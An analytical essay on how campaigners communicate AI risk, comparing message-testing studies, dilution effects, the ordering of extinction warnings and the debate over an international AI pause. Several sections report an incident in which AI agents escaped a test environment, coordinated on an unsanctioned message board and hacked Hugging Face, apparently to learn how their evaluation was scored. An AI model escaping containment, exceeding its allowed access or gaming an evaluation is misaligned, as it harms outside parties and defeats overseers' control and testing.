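According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth among adults aged 18 to 24. If the sample resembled the adult population, it included only about 120 people in that age group, so the exception is too uncertain to base a youth campaign on.

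The authors have an interest in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make AI a bigger public concern. One works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They recommend the kind of campaigns that such organisations run or advise on. More fundamentally, as with any MaxDiff ranking, respondents only judged the messages, and nobody measured whether they signed anything.

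### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail to move people to act. One is that people push away reminders of death, as terror management theory holds, though research on fear appeals gives this idea little support.

Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. In an old story, a ruler agrees to pay for a chessboard with one grain on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The last square alone requires more than nine quintillion grains. Similarly, someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace will find it hard to believe that systems which help build their own successors could slip out of control within a few years.

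The remaining barrier is the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and most people know the idea from films such as *The Terminator*.

The message test doesn't support these explanations very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality or mental health, even though they presumably also bring mass death to mind and few Americans have any experience of such weapons. People without children still ranked the messages about children second. A warning about extinction also doesn't have to mention exponential growth. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI.

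The paper also discusses the availability heuristic, which fits the results better. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Participants in focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Google searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and an international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after each of three widely reported deaths. After the last of these, in August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" also rose from almost nothing.

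This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets warnings about extinction, which are opinions about the future, against deaths that have already happened. A serious accident with an AI system that escaped human control might have an effect more like that of the suicides.

The way a message describes a harm may matter as much as the harm itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risks. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than those built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction messages usually refer to eight billion victims without naming any of them. However, the message about the therapist did have a single victim, and it did poorly. One sentence may be too short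 to make readers care about a person, or people may not recognise which messages affect them.

### The Social Change Lab experiment

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, it described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who do anything. It planned to give different people texts about different harms, then measure whether they intended to act and whether they took real steps, such as signing a petition.

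The resulting experiment had 3,467 participants and tested 11 arguments about subjects including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. In ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the lab reported that AI's environmental effects were the "strongest predictor of willingness to act", while job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety, reports scores that the lab's summary leaves out. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The essay also reports that the trial took place in March 2026, that the participants were British adults and that more than a quarter of them had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

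Neither account explains how the lab calculated the index, but 100 almost certainly just marks the top item. It can't mean that everyone who read about the environment was willing to act, since no text has that effect. Extinction came last and still scored 14, so the lab did not stretch the results to run from 0 for the worst argument to 100 for the best. The likeliest method is that it divided every result by the highest one, which would hide how large the effects were. In this invented example, two very different experiments produce the same index:

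| Harm | Index | Extra people who sign, experiment A | Extra people who sign, experiment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 10 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Jobs | 58 | 5.8 in 100 | 0.58 in 100 |
| Relationships | 38 | 3.8 in 100 | 0.38 in 100 |
| Extinction | 14 | 1.4 in 100 | 0.14 in 100 |

In experiment A, a campaign that switched its message from extinction to the environment would gain almost nine signatures for every hundred readers. In experiment B, it would gain fewer than one, so it could reasonably choose its message for other reasons.

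The index also needs a margin of error. If each participant read one argument, as the lab had planned, about 315 people read each argument. When a quarter of people sign, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about seven percentage points. Even in experiment A, the gap between the environment and extinction would be larger than chance usually produces, but the gap between the environment and jobs would not. Measuring willingness on a scale would give somewhat more precise results than a yes-or-no signature, though probably not precise enough to establish the order in the middle of the list.

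The word "predictor" is also ambiguous. If the lab compared groups that had randomly received different texts, the ranking shows the texts' effects. If it looked at which worries went together with willingness to act, the environment might come first because people who care about it have long experience of signing petitions. The first interpretation is more likely because the essay calls the trial randomised and pre-registered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before they collected data.

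The petition is the best feature of the design because signing is a real act. More than a quarter of participants signed, but that figure combines all the arguments, so it doesn't show which text persuaded them. It does show that many survey participants will sign a petition put in front of them, though outside a survey a campaign first has to get people to open the page.

### Anger

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the Social Change Lab experiment, ahead of fear and anxiety. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on current harms and on harms to others, particularly those they feel responsible for.

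This may help explain extinction's low score, since warnings about it are usually meant to frighten people. To be angry, people need someone to blame, and with a data centre they can blame the company behind it and the council that let it in. But researchers can randomly assign texts but not feelings, so people who were already inclined to protest may simply have been angrier. The lab also expected this result. In a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, published before the trial, it had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement.

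A warning about extinction could also appeal to anger, for instance by stressing that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. Neither account of the experiment mentions testing such a warning. Without that test, it's hard to tell whether people were indifferent to extinction or to the way the text described it.

Social Change Lab's proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, and ZNetwork's article reports that the fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. A result that ranks the environment first suits the lab's funder, much as a result that ranks jobs and children first suits Seismic. These interests are a reason to want the full figures for both studies, but not to dismiss either.

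### Why jobs came first in only one study

The two studies look contradictory, but they mostly agree on the harms they have in common.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | 3,467 Britons, March 2026 |
| Material | 18 short messages | 11 arguments |
| Task | Pick the most and least compelling | Read, report willingness to act, possibly sign a petition |
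| First place | Jobs | Environment |
| Last place | Existential risk | Extinction |

Jobs easily beat extinction in both the American and British trials. Harm to relationships or mental health, which are similar but not identical subjects, ranked between them each time. The environment wasn't among the six themes in the American trial. If Trippenbach and colleagues had included it, jobs might have come second, as they did in Britain. The British trial did not cover children's relationships with AI companions, the theme that came second in America, so it can't show that the environment would beat that theme.

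The tasks also differed. People asked to choose a message may pick the most familiar problem, and job losses are the harm they most often mention unprompted. But a familiar problem does not necessarily move people to political action. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or become harder to replace. Someone could therefore take a warning about AI and jobs seriously and sign up for a course, without doing anything to support a campaign for new laws.

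Americans also worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. In a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), 79% of voters were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI, and 77% were concerned that AI will eliminate whole industries faster than new ones appear. Only 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year.

Even that 56% may not reflect a specific fear. Only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason when the question didn't mention AI. Losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job at all, so some people were probably expressing a dislike of AI. The four-point gap could also be small enough to be chance.

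Environmental harm may be easier to act on because it comes from a particular building in a particular place, and residents can ask their council to refuse permission. Fear appeals work better when people believe that the recommended action helps, and opposing a local data centre is far more likely to seem useful than trying to stop superintelligence with a signature. This may be partly why the environment came first, and a warning about extinction might do better with an equally practical request.

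### What people worry about

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Its *On the Razor's Edge* describes AI as an issue about to become mainstream, because people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about.

The most common worry was that AI would disrupt relationships. About 60% of people were concerned about this, compared with 57% for jobs, and 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than average. Only 31% of the whole sample were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

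In the British trial, relationships scored 38 and jobs scored 58, but relationships should have done at least as well if concern led directly to action. The surveys used different questions and covered different countries, and adding children to the relationship text might have changed the result. Still, the scores are at least a reason to be wary of choosing a campaign's subject from a poll about worries.

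Campaigners could test how people respond to different messages instead of asking what worries them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment that researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion UK. Advertisements for local climate events reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities, with different images and either an urgent instruction or a polite invitation. A similar experiment with advertisements about AI's risks would show whether people respond to warnings about jobs, relationships or extinction.

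### The audiences Seismic recommends

Trippenbach and colleagues also used the Seismic survey to look for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. For each of 15 questions, respondents placed themselves on a slider between two opposed statements. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into fewer dimensions, the first three of which captured 49% of the variation. A statistical model then sorted people with similar positions on those dimensions into 20 groups. Seismic chose five groups because their members were more worried about AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action.

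The paper focuses on two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, use AI enthusiastically and go to far more protests than average. They are twice as likely as other people to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, tend to be older, wealthier and socially progressive. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think AI is regulated too little, the highest share of any group.

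These groups sound promising because Seismic selected them for being politically active. They vote, sign petitions and protest more than others, but they already did so about other issues, and nobody has yet shown that a message about jobs or children gets more of them to act on AI. There is also some reason to try messages about the gravest risks on the World Guardians. More than half of them worry about AI making decisions in war (57%) or politics (54%), and the paper notes that they see AI as adding to the existential risks that society already faces. A survey experiment could test the advice by randomly giving members of each group different messages and the same petition.

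### Did concern about loss of control fall by half?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that, in the Seismic survey, concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about existential risk. If this were true, it would suggest that the warnings had failed badly or even backfired.

The claim that concern has collapsed is probably wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same Seismic survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%. They argue at length that warnings about extinction don't work, so they would hardly have left out a collapse in concern, which would have been their best evidence. The Seismic survey took place in a single month, so the earlier figure must come from another poll.

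A change in the question could easily produce such a drop. If one poll asks whether people are at all concerned about losing control of AI, and another asks whether they are very concerned or has them choose their main worries from a list, the second figure will be much lower even if nobody has changed their mind. The essay also misreports the paper's third psychological barrier as a need for stories with a hero and a victim. Its scores for the Social Change Lab experiment match the order the lab gives, but the lab is the better source for the exact numbers.

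### Texts about AI's energy use

If environmental harm moves people to act, reading about it should change more than their opinion of AI's effect on the environment. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a survey experiment on this with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy, for instance by making buildings more efficient. Others read that training AI models causes carbon emissions and that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. In each group, half the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist. A control group read nothing.

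Most of the questions used a scale from −100 to +100. The table compares people who read the negative text with the control group.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 |
| Support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | −6.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 |

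The text had a large effect on people's beliefs about the environment, but its effect on support for regulation was less than a fifth as large. The effect on support was statistically significant on a one-tailed test but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. Support was already high in the control group, at 42, so it had less room to rise.

The experiment did not compare the environment with other harms, but an earlier one allows a rough comparison. Its mock news article on lost jobs, surveillance and errors raised support for regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, or 3.5% of the scale's length, while the text about energy raised it by 2.7%. The texts, questions and samples all differed, so these figures don't show that one subject works better, but they are no evidence that warnings about the environment are especially effective at changing views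 on policy.

It made little difference who delivered the message. But both messengers were neutral outsiders, and an AI company or a campaigner might have been less effective. Brodeur and colleagues also found that bad news about AI's effect on the environment worsened people's view of AI in general, including its effect on humanity. A campaign about one harm could therefore make people more receptive to warnings about others, at least as long as they remember the text.

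The drop in intended use suggests that people also respond to worry by avoiding AI themselves. The intention may not go very deep, since the negative text did not make people less interested in an AI-enabled thermostat. But avoidance is already common. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. Counts of petitions and protests would not include this kind of action.

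### Would extinction still come last?

Both rankings predate the summer of 2026, and public opinion has moved since. By the autumn, large majorities of Americans said they were worried that AI could threaten human survival. Extinction may therefore rank higher now than it did in 2025, but greater worry doesn't guarantee it.

A MaxDiff ranking only compares messages with each other, so extinction could still come last even if people have become more worried about everything to do with AI. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026), a Swedish survey carried out with Seismic, suggests that worry is broad. Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the other five countries had been a year earlier, but without earlier Swedish figures the survey can't show a trend. Existential risk also finished last when about 60% of people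 already said they were concerned about loss of control.

The better argument for a change comes from Trippenbach and colleagues' own theory. They thought that AI takeover didn't move people because nothing like it had happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August, Engagious was using the incident in focus groups as an example of an emerging problem, after more familiar ones such as jobs and data centres. People who judge risks by the examples they can remember now have one for loss of control. The incident probably helps warnings about disobedient AI systems more than it helps warnings about extinction, since nobody died.

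News can change the results of these studies quickly. During the Social Change Lab trial, participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety in the week when the press was widely reporting that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing fake nude images of real people. If one scandal can do that in a week, a ranking from October 2025 is a weak basis for a campaign in December 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues could update their ranking fairly cheaply by showing a new sample the same 18 messages, plus a few about the environment and the Hugging Face incident.

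## Does it matter whether the gravest risk comes first, last or as an addition?

The Social Change Lab and MaxDiff rankings compared messages about one harm at a time, and extinction came last in both. But a speech or leaflet can mention several harms, so campaigners also have to decide where to put extinction. They can open with it, start with harms people already know and work up to it, or mention it briefly while arguing about something else.

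People who disagree about the order often want different policies. A campaigner who wants AI companies to file annual safety reports needs much less from the public than one who wants every country to stop building superintelligence.

### Opening with extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gives three reasons for saying so bluntly. First, other organisations already offer a milder version of the message, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and "know when they're being manipulated". Third, a milder message can't produce measures this drastic, because politicians who only half understand the danger will bargain any law down until it is useless.

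According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, MIRI's staff try to sound as alarmed as the situation warrants, and no more. This policy is mainly about what to say, not which sentence to put first, though people who argue about it often treat these as the same question.

Soares defended the approach in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, possibly starting within three years. Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined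 to comment, and people who agree to read a book with that title are not typical.

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance were describing AI rules as a burden on a normal industry or a gift to its biggest firms, and he thought a bill that required only paperwork gave them no reason to think otherwise. He writes that such a modest request would look "fishy" if the bill's supporters really believed that everyone might die.

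Soares admits that the episode fits both explanations. Other people in AI safety replied that a bolder bill would have been easier to attack, and that it's hard to name anyone who would have switched to support it. They are probably right about the vote, but Soares has a better argument about the public debate, since people can't learn that extinction is the concern from a bill that barely mentions it.

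### Working up to it

John Sherman runs a non-profit that explains existential risk to the general public. He says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that campaigners have to "take side roads" to do this, and he would start with people worried about their children or a nearby data centre. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that AI safety campaigners will never match the industry's money, so they need allies who can bring large numbers of people. McCoy thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw crowds to a protest, and that they all stem from an unaccountable group of investors and executives having too much power.

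The technology entrepreneur who argued in July 2026 against opening with extinction cites the case of the British teenager Molly Russell as a precedent. After she died, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. His campaign helped to bring about the Online Safety Act, which went far beyond her case and now covers AI chatbots. The entrepreneur hopes that the testing and incident reporting that people demand to protect children will also help to control the most dangerous AI, but calls this the least proven part of the argument. The overlap may be small, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm without knowing whether a model can escape from a test environment.

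The same essay compares the roughly 300 people at the biggest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction, with the 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement built on everyone's grievances will end up dropping the issue of extinction. According to Transformer, he also thinks that popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. One reader of the entrepreneur's essay thinks extinction risk is massively overblown and would not join a movement devoted to it, but would join one that opposed the harms already visible. People like this would make the movement larger, but would presumably vote against using its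 influence on extinction.

### Mentioning it in passing

Afterthought framing presents the main point as an addition to another argument, as in "AI threatens jobs and privacy, and perhaps even our survival". Few people recommend it as a principle. People use it because they expect that an audience won't tolerate anything stronger, or because they want to keep a coalition together.

The best argument for not leading with extinction is that people can support a rule without accepting the most disputed reason for it, as participants in the Engagious focus groups did. A campaign that only wants such rules may gain little from arguing about extinction. The argument doesn't work for a campaign that wants a worldwide halt, because a halt would be a strange response to lost jobs.

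Mentioning the danger only in passing also affects how seriously people take it. Psychologists have long known that the first and last arguments in a message can carry extra weight, and have usually attributed this to attention and memory. *Inferring the importance of arguments* adds that listeners expect speakers to order their points by convention, so they judge a point's importance by its position. A listener who hears about extinction in half a sentence could reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't believe in it.

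### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious tried the gradual approach on July 28 and 29, 2026, and again on August 13 and 20. It ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. By the second round, the script had this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: OpenAI's agents escaping from their test environment, hacking others and deceiving people.
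3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening people by itself.
4. Remedies: government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced their warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

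The incident suits the purpose because it really happened and is easy to retell. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

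Some participants may have misunderstood the incident. In the second round, they brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which lorries and lawnmowers come to life and kill people. The machines in two of those films want to kill, whereas the agents were trying to do well in a test. People who expect AI to hate them may dismiss the warning when they meet a friendly chatbot. Engagious could check for such misunderstandings by asking participants to retell the incident in their own words.

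The story probably did make catastrophe more plausible, but these tests can't show by how much. Engagious also made other changes to the script. The second version said openly that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the better-liked claim that AI is dehumanising. The news also changed between rounds as the extent of the break-in came to light. Nobody randomly assigned participants to a script, so the two rounds may have attracted different kinds of people. Engagious gives no group sizes, but focus groups usually have about ten members, which would mean a few dozen people per round. The firm also has a commercial reason to be upbeat, since it promises clients that they can proceed "knowing that your message will work".

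More importantly, Engagious never varied the order. The firm decided beforehand to begin with current concerns and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophe, so no group heard about catastrophe first. The result fits MIRI's view as well as Sherman's, because the improvement came from a better reason to believe in the danger, and that reason might have worked just as well in the opening sentence.

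The order of the risks did not remove political differences over the remedy. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Engagious also tested an opposing, optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. That is encouraging for campaigners, but a more persuasive opponent might attack the step from one break-in to human extinction. Counterarguments may have reversed the effect of AI Impacts' texts.

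### The dilution effect

Adding present harms to a warning about extinction could also weaken it. Psychologists use the term "dilution effect" for the way extra information of little value reduces the force of strong information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981 by asking people to predict a student's grades. People made confident predictions when they knew only that the student studied either three or 31 hours a week. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, they predicted grades closer to the average.

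Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 students. They described a student called Robert and added either irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis, or facts that mattered, such as whether he found his courses interesting. Half the participants expected to explain their thinking in an interview afterwards. The table shows how far the participants' predictions of Robert's grade were from 3.0, the average grade.

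| What participants knew about Robert | No interview | Expected an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours of study and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant facts nearly halved the effect of the study hours, and almost eliminated it among participants who expected to justify their answers in an interview. These participants tried so hard to use every fact that they read meaning into irrelevant ones. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable, and so would get poor grades, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Legislators and their advisers also have to justify their conclusions, so padding a briefing for them may do more harm than padding a leaflet for the public.

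Additional facts that supported the same conclusion did not dilute the case for it. Whether mentioning present harms dilutes a warning therefore depends on what the listener is trying to judge. Job losses are a reason to think that governments should regulate AI, but they are almost irrelevant to whether AI could escape human control. Mentioning them might strengthen a case for regulation but weaken the case that AI could cause human extinction.

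*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* found, in an experiment about a consumer product, that irrelevant details weakened the influence of useful information, and attributes this partly to people's assumption that speakers mention only what matters. Peters and Rothbart argue instead, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, that irrelevant details weaken a prediction when they make a person seem less typical of a category, and can strengthen it when they make the person seem more typical. For example, sleeping until noon might fit most people's picture of an idle student, while playing tennis doesn't. By that logic, stories of AI deceiving its users might make a warning about loss of control more convincing even if they prove little, because they fit the picture of an untrustworthy machine.

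Weak arguments can also undermine strong ones, although being persuaded is different from predicting grades. *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages* (Friedrich and Smith, 1998) builds on an experiment that found this effect, and *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) examined it in four experiments on political and health topics. The evidence closest to AI is less consistent. *When Less is More* tested the effect on subjects that included AI regulation. Its first study suggested that adding a weak argument made a message less persuasive, the second failed to replicate this, and the third found the effect when the weak argument went against people's initial position.

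Campaigners should probably cut weak points, such as the claim that AI makes its users stupid, but they have no good reason to cut strong ones about jobs or children. A warning about extinction is itself a weak point to people who find the idea absurd, and adding it could dilute a solid case about child safety and lose their support.

### Climate policy's side benefits

Climate campaigners faced a similar choice a decade earlier. Cutting emissions can also create jobs and clean the air, and many campaigners hoped that these side benefits would win over people who did not care about the climate. Bain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Those who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act, including those who doubted that climate change was real. But these expectations may not have caused their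 willingness, because people who already like a policy tend to believe good things about it.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested the idea in two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total. Some texts justified climate policy by new technology and green jobs, stronger communities or better health instead of the dangers of climate change. They concluded that such simple reframing is unlikely to raise public support, and that campaigners might as well keep climate risk as their main argument. With only a few hundred people for each text, the experiments could have missed a gain of two or three points. The experiments also tested replacing the main justification, which is different from adding a second one.

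In an experiment by Evans, Maio and colleagues (2013), participants read that car-sharing helps the environment, that it saves money, or both, and later had a chance to recycle. Those who had read only about the environment recycled more than a control group, but those who had read both reasons did not, perhaps because the mention of money stopped them from thinking of themselves as people who care about the environment.

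This suggests that supporters recruited over jobs may not go on to worry about extinction. They may come to see AI as a matter of their own interests and judge the next demand on that basis. But recycling and car-sharing are everyday habits, so this is at most a reason to ask new supporters, some months later, whether they have become more concerned about the gravest risks.

### When listeners notice the aim

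If a campaign talks about children while its leaders worry mainly about extinction, people who find out may feel tricked. Soares's remark about fishiness and MIRI's claim that audiences notice manipulation both depend on this, and neither is backed by much evidence. But suspicion of the field does exist. In a survey of AI safety experts that Transformer describes, the researcher Richard Ngo said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust people's stated motives when these lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking".

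The complaint doesn't apply equally to every gradual message. The Engagious script brought up catastrophe within a single sitting, so participants could see where it was going and object. A campaign that recruits parents by warning them about chatbots, and tells them about extinction a year later or never, is hiding something from them.

Petty and Cacioppo (1979) told some students beforehand that a message about university rules was meant to persuade them. This made the message less persuasive, but only when the rules would affect the students themselves. If AI warnings work similarly, suspicion of the speaker's intent will weaken them most among parents and workers whose jobs are threatened, the people the gradual approach tries to recruit.

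In the same experiment, though, telling people the purpose in advance made them resist. A campaigner who begins with "I want to convince you that AI could kill everyone" may meet similar resistance. The case for candour is that people who discover a concealed purpose later may stop trusting the speaker on every subject, which Petty and Cacioppo did not measure. An experiment on AI warnings could measure this by giving everyone the same message about children, telling half of them afterwards what the sender's main concern was, and then asking everyone whether they still trusted the sender.

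### One message in three orders

The following invented message uses nearly the same words each time.

- **Extinction first:** "AI that escapes human control could kill everyone. In July, AI agents got out of a test and hacked another company. AI is also putting people out of work. Companies should have to pass outside safety tests."
- **Extinction last:** "AI is putting people out of work. In July, AI agents got out of a test and hacked another company. AI that escapes human control could kill everyone. Companies should have to pass outside safety tests."
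- **Extinction in passing:** "AI is putting people out of work and could even kill everyone. In July, AI agents got out of a test and hacked another company. Companies should have to pass outside safety tests."

The first version makes clear that the tests are meant to prevent extinction. But a listener who finds the opening ridiculous may stop listening before hearing about July, the only evidence for the opening claim. Others may wonder why someone who expects a catastrophe asks for so little, as Soares suspected people did about SB 1047.

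In the second version, the hack comes before the claim it supports, so extinction seems less far-fetched. The sentence about work is the weak point, because safety tests won't save anyone's job and a listener worried about losing theirs may feel that the speaker changed the subject.

In the third version, extinction sounds like an exaggerated complaint about unemployment. The hack sounds like a computer security problem, and the tests sound like a defence against hackers. A listener could agree with all of it and still not know what the speaker fears most.

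A campaigner could also drop the sentence about jobs and open with the hack: "In July, AI agents got out of a test and hacked another company. If more capable AI escapes human control, it could kill everyone. Companies should have to pass outside safety tests." This version starts with something that has happened, as the gradual approach recommends, and states the real concern in the second sentence, which should satisfy MIRI. Some people who care only about jobs would stop listening, but they might have done so anyway once the message moved on from jobs.

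## Why is a call for an international pause heard as a call for one country to stop?

Most campaigners for a pause in AI want several countries to stop together, but critics often respond as if the campaigners wanted one country to stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander mocked this habit in his 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A Supporter proposes that America negotiate an agreement with China that both sides could check and enforce. An Opponent replies, "We can't unilaterally pause AI! China would destroy us!"

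The Supporter then offers the Opponent some better objections. China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. A pause might cost the world the benefits of AI or shut down the chatbots people already use. The Supporter also has answers to these objections. Each country could monitor the other's data centres, and the two governments could agree beforehand on what would start and end a pause. Existing models could keep running because the pause would stop only the training of new ones. The Opponent ignores all of this and attacks a unilateral pause until someone cuts the microphone.

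Alexander wrote in the comments that about 80% of the articles he had read against a pause follow this pattern. The figure is his impression rather than a count. Many commenters called the Opponent a straw man.

### Do campaigners want a unilateral pause?

Alexander says "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause, and quotes three sources as evidence. One is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which the goal is for enough major powers to show they are willing to halt, so that no country falls behind by stopping. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, fits that goal because it places the same duties on "each Party".

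David Krueger, who spoke at the 2026 protests in San Francisco, described a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world. This matches what the protesters asked for. The organiser Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that they wanted chief executives to commit to stopping "if every other major AI company (and China) does the same".

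The third source is PauseAI, and Alexander's case is weaker for it. He accurately quotes the group's *FAQ*, where it says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. But he doesn't mention PauseAI's proposal. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) wrote that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States. The group added only in the next paragraph that the pause has to be global, because countries can't be expected to stop for long while others carry on. PauseAI (2025) kept the sentence about individual countries in the February 2025 version, but added that both the United States and China were crucial to a treaty.

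In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI explains that it does not expect any single country to pause, which is why it wants an international agreement. This doesn't quite contradict its statement that the United States should pause "right now", because a group can believe both that every country should stop now and that none will do so alone. But an American who reads that statement and concludes that PauseAI wants the United States to pause now has understood it correctly.

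### The Treasury Secretary's remark

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He sounds like Alexander's Opponent, but he almost certainly knew that a joint pause was an option. In May he had discussed AI safeguards with Chinese officials at a summit in Beijing, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The calls for restraint in the news that week were also for joint action. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI companies were saying they could not safely slow down on their own and wanted governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

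Bessent therefore understood the proposal but rejected it as unworkable. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly takes his remark to assume that China would not cooperate. It notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind.

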